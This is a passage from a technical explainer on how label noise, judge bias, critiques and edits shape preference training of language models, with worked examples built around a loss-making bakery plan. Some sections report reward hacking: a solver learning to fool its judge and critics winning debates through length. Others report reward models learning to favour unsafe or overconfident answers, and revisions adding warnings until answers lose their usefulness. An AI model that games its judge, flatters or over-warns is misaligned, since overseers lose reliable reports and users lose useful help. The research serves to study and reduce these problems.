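With p at 0.9 and e at 0.2, this is 0.74. A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, less than half the true gap. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger preference.

| True chance of winning | True gap | Chance in the data | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
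| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The better answer still wins more often as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. But with 20% of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so strong preferences shrink the most, and a disastrous answer looks only slightly worse than a mediocre one.

Flipped labels directly affect the trained model. In standard training, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 1 and a true preference of 99%, correct labels would multiply the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's by 99. With the flips, that ratio is multiplied by about 4.

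### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for the flips without finding them. Let L(w, l) be the usual DPO loss on a pair with recorded winner w and loser l, and L(l, w) the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. Their robust loss is

[ (1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w) ] / (1 − 2e).

When e is 0.2, the robust loss is 4/3 of the loss on the recorded label minus 1/3 of the loss on the reversed one. Suppose a pair's true label gives a loss of A and the opposite label gives B. In the 80% of cases where the recorded label is right, the robust loss is 4A/3 − B/3. In the other 20%, it is 4B/3 − A/3. The weighted average is A, the loss a clean label would have given.

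An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, adds the loss for the reversed label, whereas the robust version subtracts it. Under conservative DPO, the gradient on a pair reaches zero when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − e, where e is the flip rate. With 20% of labels flipped, the model therefore settles at 80% even on correctly labeled pairs. A flexible enough model can lower the robust loss without limit by favoring the recorded winner of every pair, including the flipped ones, because the correction is exact only on average over many labels and most pairs have just one.

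Flipped labels also make preference data less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies and a starting model that covers the relevant answers well, the error is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters, n the number of pairs and e the fraction of labels flipped. By this bound, n noisy pairs are about as useful as n(1 − 2e)² clean ones, so 1,000 pairs are equivalent to about 360 clean pairs if 20% of the labels are flipped, and to about 40 if 40% are flipped.

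The theory assumes that the engineer knows e, although in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation. It also assumes that e is the same for every pair, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that real disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts.

Newer methods treat pairs individually. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests several of them on UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from ratings of the answers, after flipping some labels at random. A reward model compared each trained model with one trained with plain DPO on the original labels, so a win rate of 50% means doing as well as plain DPO without the flips. Plain DPO scored 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. The paper's own method, which weights each pair by how reliable its label seems, scored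 53.4% and 55.1% at the same rates.

A method can't really benefit from extra errors, so part of this lead probably has nothing to do with undoing the flips. Results for *PLC-DPO* (2026), a rival method that corrects labels during training, also suggest this. It did about equally well, even though its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance. Some of the original labels may also be wrong, in which case these methods could gain by reducing the influence of both old and new errors.

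### Finding wrong labels before training

Engineers can also clean the dataset before training in the ordinary way. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods, most of which find suspicious labels and then either remove the preference pair or flip its label.

The simplest detector uses GPT-4o as a judge. It scores both answers and treats the label as wrong if the recorded loser scores higher. The reward-gap method trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and averages their scores. It flags the pairs in which the recorded winner has the smallest lead or is furthest behind, on the theory that wrong labels will not fit the pattern in the rest of the data. A third method scores both answers with six publicly available reward models and flags a pair if a majority of them, or in a stricter version all six, score the recorded loser higher.

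Yeh and Li used each cleaned dataset to train Llama 3 8B with DPO, and a separate reward model scored the results. The table shows average scores on four public datasets, some labeled by people and others by language models.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
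| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the best score on every dataset. Removal beat flipping in 13 of the 16 direct comparisons, and flipping often produced a worse model than no cleaning.

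Individual numbers in the table may be unreliable. The pairs flagged by a unanimous vote of the six reward models are a subset of those flagged by a majority vote. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the smaller set cut the score to 3.27 while removing the larger set raised it to 8.48, which label errors alone can't easily explain. Nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could measure how the trained models performed but not how many errors each detector caught.

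They put the best share of data to remove at 20% to 30%, roughly the known error rate of Anthropic-HH. But on UltraFeedback, removing data with the reward-gap method scored worse than leaving the data uncleaned at every share they tried, from 10% to 40%.

The benchmark also includes the robust loss, which, without cleaning, scored lower than plain DPO on all four datasets (for example, 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic-HH). Poor settings could explain this, but the result is a reason to doubt that success on artificial flips carries over to the errors in real data. Majority-vote removal raised the robust loss's score on every dataset, but never to the level of plain DPO on uncleaned data.

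### Why flipping often loses

Removing flagged pairs can work better than flipping them, partly because flipping turns wrongly flagged labels into new errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 200 pairs, of which 120 really are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 800 pairs with 80 errors. Flipping them keeps all 1,000 pairs but leaves 160 errors, made up of the 80 that the detector missed and 80 correct labels that were reversed. By the n(1 − 2e)² rule, the dataset was equivalent to 360 clean pairs before cleaning, and is equivalent to 512 after removal and 462 after flipping.

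With a better detector, flipping works better than removal. If 180 of the 200 flagged labels are wrong, removal gives the equivalent of 722 clean pairs and flipping gives 846. In this example, the two methods break even when about 70% of the flagged labels are wrong. This is only a rough guide, because the errors that remain after cleaning won't be random.

Flipping also assumes that one of the two answers is worth learning from. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Models tend to respond to these with generic or invented text, and flipping the label doesn't improve either answer.

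*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a stricter rule for flipping. To build a trusted set of 256 pairs, it flips a label only if three different language models all judge it wrong. In the benchmark, however, flipping after a unanimous vote lowered the score on three of the four datasets.

### Asking people about the doubtful pairs

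If automatic detectors make too many mistakes, people can check the pairs that look most doubtful. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to choose those pairs:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, then scores the same pairs. The researchers sort them by how far the labeled winner leads.
3. Labels near the top of the list stay as they are. At the very bottom, where the labeled winner trails badly, the method flips labels automatically. People label the pairs next to that stretch.
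4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the pairs near the top. Much of the doubtful middle is left out at first.
5. The process repeats with the new reward model.

On HH-RLHF, the same Anthropic collection, GPT-4o's labels led to 74.7% agreement with human preferences on test pairs. Using human labels for 6% of the data raised agreement to 89.6%. Each of these human labels improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a human label on a randomly chosen pair.

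Xu and colleagues then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset and trained a chatbot on those labels with DPO. Its answers beat the starting model's 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a chatbot trained entirely on human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. They attribute the lead over full human labeling to leaving out the noisiest pairs.

The ranking can't catch errors that the reward model makes with confidence. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model in training favored the correct answer by 5.5 points on its own implicit scale. A method that looks for pairs with the most left to learn would rate this one as excellent training data. Huang and colleagues instead subtract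 the size of the language model's preference from the size of the reward gap, whichever answer each model favors. Pairs on which the two models strongly disagree then score low (0.7 for this one), because either model could be wrong.

### Labels from very small models

The labeler doesn't have to be a strong model. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, fine-tune a model with at most half a billion parameters on a fraction of the human labels, and it then labels the remaining pairs. A larger model trains on those labels, with each pair weighted by

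2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5).

A pair on which the small model is undecided gets a weight of 0, and one on which it is 90% sure gets 0.8.

On HH-RLHF, a model trained this way with 20% of the human labels scored 70.3%, slightly above the 69.7% for DPO with all of them. This is surprising, because the small models agreed with the human labels on only about 64% of pairs. The weighting may help by concentrating training on clear-cut cases. In an earlier test, training on only the 30% of pairs the small model was most confident about also beat training on the human labels.

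Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so a lead of 0.6 points in this comparison means little. The scores also have different baselines. Each score counts how often a reward model prefers the trained model's answer to the answer from that model's starting version, and the starting versions differed because each had first learned to copy the answers its own labeler preferred.

### Flipping labels that people meant

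Even when a label correctly records what an annotator wants, the developer may not want a model to learn that preference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such preferences without deciding in advance what to look for.

The tool converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, learns 32 features that describe how paired answers differ, using about four for any given pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis." Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

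The researchers applied it to seven datasets, including one from LMArena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers. The strongest preference in the LMArena data was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was most pronounced, one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

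Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where random guessing scores 25%. Its scores on other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. This small set of well-chosen flips removed a strong bias toward unsafe answers, but the reward model is still a poor guide because it fails more than half of the safety test.

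The flips worked even though there was no evidence that the voters had made mistakes. They replaced the voters' preference with the developer's, which is a decision about values rather than a correction of errors. The annotators who labeled HH-RLHF would have sided with the developer, since they disliked answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues also recalculated LMArena's chatbot rankings with the flipped labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on its rating scale.

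### Errors that all point the same way

Replacing human labels with a judge's can reduce the number of errors and still do more damage to the reward model. Suppose 10% of pairs compare a plain, correct answer with a polished, wrong one. Human annotators get 20% of all pairs wrong at random, while a judge gets every pair of this kind wrong and no others, so it makes half as many mistakes. A reward model trained on the human labels would still learn that the correct answers are better, but with a smaller reward gap. A model trained on the judge's labels would learn the opposite, and more of those labels would make it more certain. Setting e to 10% in the robust loss wouldn't help, because the flip rate within this group is 100%.

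Xu and colleagues provide evidence that real judges err in this way. They ran their method for five rounds without human labels, so the reward model had only GPT-4o's labels to learn from. Agreement with human preferences started at 75.0% and ended at 75.7%. If GPT-4o's mistakes had been scattered, the reward model should have averaged many of them out.

Human errors aren't always random either. For example, the on-the-spot ratings of the shopping assistants were inflated. In HH-RLHF, annotators marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question, and Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether. A judge is most useful when its biases differ from the annotators', and a panel is most useful when its judges have different biases. The success of majority voting in the cleaning benchmark is consistent with this, although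 reward models trained on similar data may miss the same errors.

### Judges that favor their own students

Developers often use the same strong model to produce training data and to grade the model trained on it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) show in *Preference Leakage* that this inflates the grades. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. All three large models then judged the students against one another.

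The leakage score measures how much more often a judge picks its own student than the two judges do on average. If GPT-4o picks its student 60% of the time and Gemini picks that same student 40% of the time, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than the average. The score averages this excess over both judges. For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama.

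The judges seem to favor their students' answers because the writing style is familiar. This bias didn't depend on recognizing the students, since the judges could identify their answers no better than by guessing. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep the content, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Relabeling carries over much less of this bias than copying does. When the large models only chose between two existing answers and the student learned from those choices through DPO, the leakage score was 5.2%. A student that never trains on the judge's writing has fewer chances to pick up its style. Some bias remains, though, and it is larger on subjective questions than on mathematics, so it probably affects advice more than arithmetic.

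Using a different model as the judge helps if it is different enough. The score was 8.9% when the judge came from the same series as the model that generated the data, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it came from an older generation by the same company. In a separate test against human judgments, Li and colleagues found that using held-out examples to adjust the judge's scores reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while instructions in the prompt did not.

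### When both answers share a flaw

Suppose the bakery dataset contains two answers to the plan that loses $6 per box. One praises the plan warmly and the other praises it in a more measured tone, but neither mentions the loss. Let q₁ and q₂ be the quality of the answers in every other respect, and c the penalty that each deserves for missing the loss. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards:

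(q₁ − c) − (q₂ − c) = q₁ − q₂.

The penalty c cancels because both responses omit the warning. The probability of each label is the same whether c is 1 or 1,000, so the label gives no information about c. Flipping the label changes whether the model learns to prefer measured or warm praise, but teaches it nothing about the missing warning. A perfect judge, the robust loss and a panel of human experts all have the same problem.

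Movva and colleagues make the same point about whole datasets by distinguishing the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair reflect secular values, or both reflect traditional ones, no labels can show which the annotators prefer. The flips on the LMArena data worked because one of the two answers was a refusal. If both chatbots had complied with the toxic request, the better label would only have favored the more polished harmful answer.

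The argument holds in full only if the flaw is shared across the dataset. If other pairs contrast an answer that catches a pricing error with one that misses it, a reward model can learn to penalize the error from those pairs and apply the penalty to the bakery plan. But shared flaws are likely to be common when one model writes both answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) observe more generally in *Alignment Tampering* that the model in training generates the answers being compared, and that labels record which answer is better but not why, so the model's biases can survive the labeling.

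Removing the bakery pair would stop the model from learning to prefer one kind of empty praise to another. With ratings, an annotator could also penalize both answers by giving each 1 out of 5. To penalize the missing warning with a preference label, someone has to add an answer that includes the warning, for example by editing one of the two answers and pairing the edited version with the original.

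## Editing answers with synthetic critiques

Language models can edit stored answers in bulk, usually with a critique to guide them. For the bakery record, the process has four steps:

1. The assistant drafts an answer, which calls the plan exciting and ready to launch.
2. A critic names the fault: the answer overlooks that each $20 box costs $26 to bake and deliver.
3. An editor revises the draft. The new answer praises the idea but warns that each box loses $6.
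4. Engineers train on the result.

One model can write the draft, the critique and the revision. The user's rating of 5 out of 5 no longer applies to the revised answer. Engineers can then fine-tune on the revision, use the revision and draft as a pair of preferred and rejected answers, or train the model to write the critique.

The pair now carries the information that was missing when both answers lacked the warning. If the revision deserves a reward of q and the draft deserves q − c, the difference is

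q − (q − c) = c.

The penalty for missing the loss remains, and everything the two answers share cancels.

### Revising by written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used this loop to make an Anthropic assistant less harmful without human labels for harm. People supplied only 16 written principles and a few worked examples. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. The model then criticizes the draft because hacking the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against hacking.

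The researchers collected four successive revisions for each of 182,831 requests, using a randomly chosen principle for each revision. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the assistant that wrote the drafts, but more harmful than one trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for harm. It became less harmful than the latter only after a second training stage, which used reinforcement learning with preference labels for harm that were also supplied by a model.

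The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions kept raising the harmlessness score while lowering the helpfulness score. Similarly, an editor told to look for risks might add warnings to the bakery answer with each revision until little useful advice remained.

The critiques' contribution is less clear. When Bai and colleagues asked models to revise their answers without a critique, small models did worse, but large ones did about equally well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even when its revisions improved the answers. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent, although an inaccurate critique is a poor guide to why an answer changed.

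*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a better way to test a critique's value. The same editor revises each draft four times: with no critique, with a generic critique, with a critique of a different draft, and with the draft's own critique. The critique of a different draft has the usual style and length but no relevant content, so if the draft's own critique leads to a better revision, the advantage must come from its comments on that draft.

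### Changing as little as possible

A revision is most informative when it differs from the draft only in the fault it fixes. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a method called CLAIR. Llama 3 8B writes a draft, and GPT-4 Turbo improves it with as few changes as possible, without a separate critique. The revision is then labeled as preferred over the draft in a preference pair.

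The experiments compared CLAIR with three other ways to build pairs of answers from the same 32,000 prompts. For each method, the table shows how many tokens the two answers in a pair shared and the largest gain, in percentage points, that preference training produced on two versions of a question-answering benchmark.

| Source of the pair | Shared tokens | Gain, June version | Gain, August version |
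|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and minimal revision (CLAIR) | 43% | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two drafts, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39% | 4.65 | 5.35 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked | 18% | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| Draft and a new GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24% | −1.20 | 2.25 |

The last row is the most informative because its winners also came from GPT-4 Turbo. Plain fine-tuning on those winners raised the June score by 2.45 points, so the answers were useful. But they differed from the drafts in many ways, and preference training can exploit any of those differences, including ones unrelated to quality.

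CLAIR's lead over ranked drafts is less certain. It was only 0.6 points on the August version, and ranked drafts did better on a separate test judged by a language model. The figures also come from the best of 18 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). CLAIR's average gain across checkpoints on the June version was 2.93.

The training method also mattered. With DPO, CLAIR's best gain on the June version was only 0.55 points, while ranked drafts gained 4.00. The method behind CLAIR's best result is designed to avoid DPO's preference displacement by explicitly raising the winning answer's probability and lowering the losing one's. Raising the winner's probability makes sense only if the winner is better than what the model already writes, so a weak editor could make a strong model worse.

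Even a minimal revision can change more than one thing. In one example from the paper, a draft says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, when three are. GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number but also mentions "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital." The researchers had asked it to improve clarity, correctness and engagement, so training on the draft and revision as a pair rewards both accurate counting and promotional prose.

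### Human critics and editors

People can write the critiques and revisions too. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 result by Welleck and colleagues that written feedback based on the correct answer can help more than a numerical rating. *HelpSteer3* collected feedback from people because most advice has no correct answer to compare it with.

More than 7,000 annotators took part in the project. Some wrote comments of 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was, and others edited 14,461 of the answers to address those comments. The researchers excluded answers that most annotators considered perfect or completely unhelpful, since perfect answers need no editing and completely unhelpful ones need to be replaced.

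They then trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write feedback and another to edit. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the two models raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger model, Nemotron 70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0. An editor trained without feedback lowered Nemotron's score slightly, to 84.5, while a comparable editor with feedback raised it to 86.4. These differences are close to the margin of error, and on easier requests the editor without feedback did better.

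The edited answers also worked as training data. Nemotron rose from 85.0 to 88.4 after fine-tuning on edited versions of its own answers, which a reward model had helped to select. Llama 3.1 8B improved much more, from 18.3 to 55.5, but it was also learning to copy a far stronger model.

### Learning to write the critique

Engineers can skip the revision and train on the critique. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trains a model to write a critique c of a possibly wrong answer y to a question x by maximizing log P(c | x, y). After training, the model answers new questions without writing a critique.

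The researchers took 50,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, from a dataset with many wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote a critique of the dataset's answer to each question and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three models with about 7 billion parameters.

| What the model learned to write | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
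|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| The stored answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Stored answers that GPT-4o approved | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| New answers by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

A model can learn from criticizing wrong answers, even though copying them is harmful. Critiques are also longer than many answers, but length doesn't explain the whole gain from training on them, since Qwen2.5-Math still reached 55.2% with shorter critiques. Training it on critiques by the weaker GPT-4o mini brought it to 52.0%, slightly above the result of training it to copy GPT-4o's answers.

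The two largest gains call for some caution because they came from Qwen models. Robert and Qader (2026) note in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that even a random training signal can raise Qwen models' math scores, an effect researchers have not found in some other model families. DeepSeek-Math's 3.5-point gain over the best form of copying may therefore be a more reliable measure of what critiques add.

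Newer models that reason at length need different data. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training such a model on the short critiques from this dataset made it worse. Before further training, the model often "corrected" answers that were already right. Training it on its own longer critiques, and then with reinforcement learning, made it better at leaving correct answers alone.

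Software agents can also learn from critiques. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes training an agent on an expert's comments about its individual steps, with ten times as much weight on wrong steps as on right ones. The agent learned more from the comments than from the corrected actions alone. Giving the expert extra information about the task improved its critiques more than detailed prompting did, though such information can leak into what the agent learns.

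### Keeping the correct steps

The wording of a critique affects what a model learns from it. Suppose an assistant works through the bakery's finances in three steps: each box sells for $20, each costs $26, so each earns $6. A critic could write a new solution, could quote the last step and explain the error, or could repeat the first two steps and replace the third with "so each loses $6."

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, favor the last option. In self-distillation, one model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also sees the critique f, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The effect of the critique on token yₜ is

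Aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) − log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens).

A positive Aₜ makes the token more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the critique lowers the probability of the incorrect "earns" from 60% to 3%, Aₜ is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3. If it raises the probability of the correct "$26" from 80% to 96%, Aₜ is about 0.18.

The experiment used a student model with 1.7 billion parameters and a critic model with 32 billion. The critic received a reference solution, copied the student's correct steps verbatim, and rewrote the wrong ones in the student's style. After training on 282 mathematics problems, the student attempted each of 30 new problems 12 times.

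| Training signal | Correct attempts, out of 360 | Problems solved by majority vote, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 71 (19.7%) | 8 |
| Full reference solution | 110 (30.6%) | 13 |
| Step-by-step critique | 129 (35.8%) | 17 |

The step-by-step critique beat the binary reward by 16.1 percentage points and the full solution by 5.3. The size of the second gap is uncertain because it amounts to only 19 attempts on a small set of problems, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint separately for each measure.

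The scores for individual tokens help explain the difference. A reference solution usually takes another route or uses other notation, so a teacher given that solution penalizes even the student's correct steps. Critiques that called a step correct without repeating it had a similar effect. Critiques that quoted a wrong step before correcting it caused the opposite problem, because the teacher tended to copy the quotation and so rewarded the error. When an attempt was poor from the start, the critic had to write a new solution, and the method lost its advantage.

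*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) supports part of this account. It uses critiques of other problems as a placebo. Real critiques shifted the teacher's probabilities from the student's errors toward self-correcting phrases, while the reference solution did not. The paper also splits a critique into a quotation that locates the error and a reason that explains it. Kara and Ersoy's results suggest that the quotation should be handled carefully, at least when the teacher can copy it.

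### Rewarding accuracy or persuasion

A judge or reward model can read a critique before it scores an answer. Wang, Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that critiques from models trained to write them help reward models more than critiques from general-purpose models do. The hard part of training a model to write critiques is deciding what to reward.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) began with an adversarial reward in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model solves a mathematics problem, a second copy criticizes the solution, and a weaker model judges whether the final answer is correct. The solver earns r, the share of the judge's votes in its favor, and the critic earns 1 − r. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the known answers. Without the critic, accuracy then fell as the solver learned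 to fool the judge, but training with the critic kept it near its peak for longer.

The critic also misled the judge. In early trials, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored objecting, and late in training the critics rarely conceded.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used the known answers to train the critic while the solver stayed fixed. They compared two rewards:

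- **Accuracy:** the critic earns a reward if its own verdict on the solution is correct.
- **Persuasion:** the critic earns a reward if it leads the judge to the correct verdict.

The critic learned to give accurate verdicts reasonably well but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues caution that the two reward scores aren't directly comparable, and suggest that the judge may have been too noisy or too unlikely to change its judgment. Even so, the critic could recognize many errors that it struggled to convey.

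Neither reward guarantees that a critique will help an editor. A critic can correctly reject the bakery answer for a bad reason, such as its informal tone, and still earn the accuracy reward. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds a step that selects high-quality critiques from a weak model before a stronger model learns from them. A filter could keep a critique only if it leads to a correct revision. That works where someone can check the revised answer, which is much harder for business advice than for mathematics.

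### Recognizing the editor

Editors leave traces unrelated to the faults they fix. When Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked a general-purpose model to revise answers, some revisions began with phrases such as "Here's the edited response." Human edits to programming answers added an average of 782 characters. After Llama 3.1 8B trained on edited answers, its answers grew from about 1,300 characters to 3,400, although some of that growth may reflect the style of the stronger model that wrote the drafts.

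An editor can also learn to copy an answer instead of fixing it. Before reinforcement learning, the trained editor returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear faults. Good human edits keep most of the original text, so the editor can easily predict most of the tokens by copying.

These habits become a problem when every revision wins its pair. If the editor's style earns an extra reward of a, the difference between the revised bakery answer and the draft is

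(q + a) − (q − c) = c + a.

One pair can't show how much of the total comes from the warning and how much from the style. More pairs may make the problem worse, because the editor fixes a different fault each time but leaves the same traces of style. A reward model could then predict nearly every label by detecting the editor's style. An assistant trained on its scores might learn to write long, measured answers that still don't mention the $6.

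Using edited answers on both sides of a comparison helps. In *HelpSteer3*, half of the pairs used to train the editor's reward model compared a good human edit with a bad one that had ignored the feedback, so the reward model couldn't identify the better answer in those pairs just by detecting which one had been edited. But the bad edits were on average 122 characters shorter than the originals, and the good ones slightly longer, so the reward model could still use length as a clue.

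Another check is a placebo edit. An engineer can ask the editor to rephrase the bakery draft without adding the warning, then see whether the draft's score rises. If it does, the reward model is responding to something other than the correction.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more systematic check, in which a language model changes one attribute of an answer and then changes it back. Both rewrites contain traces of the model's editing, so comparing them cancels those traces on average.

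Suppose a reward model gives the bakery draft a score of 1. The editor adds the warning but also makes other changes, and the score rises to 4. The editor then removes only the warning, and the score falls to 2.2. The warning appears to add 3 points if we compare the first two versions, but 1.8 if we compare the last two. The remaining 1.2 points came from the editor's other changes.

The researchers tested the method on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a movie review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A single rewrite makes the opening vowel look 2 points worse than a consonant. When GPT-4o then restored the vowel, the typos stayed fixed and the score remained −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly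 shows no effect. Across the dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero regardless of how many typos were added.

They also applied the method to leading reward models. Simple comparisons of long and short answers had suggested a strong preference for length, but most of it disappeared with double rewriting. Longer answers in the data apparently had other qualities that the reward models rewarded.

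The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The editor's side effects must be the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's own effect. Edits that add or remove a warning could easily break the first assumption. If the editor adds an apologetic tone with the warning and removes both together, the method counts the tone's effect as part of the warning's.

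Double rewriting could also produce training pairs, with the version with the warning as the winner and the version without it as the loser. Reber and colleagues use double rewriting only to measure reward models, so its value for training is untested. The loser would no longer be the assistant's own draft, so training on these pairs might do less to correct the mistakes the assistant makes.

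## What leaks when the labeler already knows the answer

Critics and editors often know the correct answer beforehand, as the critic in Kara and Ersoy's experiment did. This makes their labels more accurate, but it also lets them write reasoning that reaches the answer without showing how anyone could have found it.

Suppose a puzzle asks for a whole number n that satisfies a complicated equation, and the answer is 17. A labeler who knows this can write "Try n = 17" and verify that it works. Every line is correct, but nothing in the puzzle suggests trying 17. A model trained on many such solutions learns to confidently name a number, which won't help it solve a new puzzle.

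### Reasoning backward from the answer

Zelikman and colleagues built this kind of labeling into STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, in 2022. The method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers keep the attempts that end in the right answer.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
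3. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the model on both sets of reasoning, as if it had reached every answer unaided.

Without the second step, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails. But a check on the final answer lets through any reasoning that reaches the correct answer, even if the reasoning is unsound.

Suppose the question is whether the bakery will survive its first year, and the hint is "no." The model can cite the $6 loss on each box, which it could have found without the hint. Now suppose a flood closed a bakery with a sound plan. The model still has to justify "no," so it might give the short menu as the reason. Both explanations pass the check, but the second trains the model to treat short menus as a sign of failure. As with return tags, luck has leaked into the label. The puzzle shows that a known answer can leak even when luck plays no part.

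### One model as teacher and student

In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher uses the answer to score the student's text instead of writing its own. Kara and Ersoy gave the teacher critiques, but it can receive any privileged information (facts the student doesn't see), such as a worked solution. The teacher calculates a probability for every possible next token at each position in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

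The method gives the student feedback on every token without needing a larger model. According to Robert and Qader, who reviewed the field in August 2026, two groups proposed versions of it within days of each other. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), by Zhao and colleagues, gives the teacher a reference solution. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, gives the teacher feedback such as the error messages from running the student's code.

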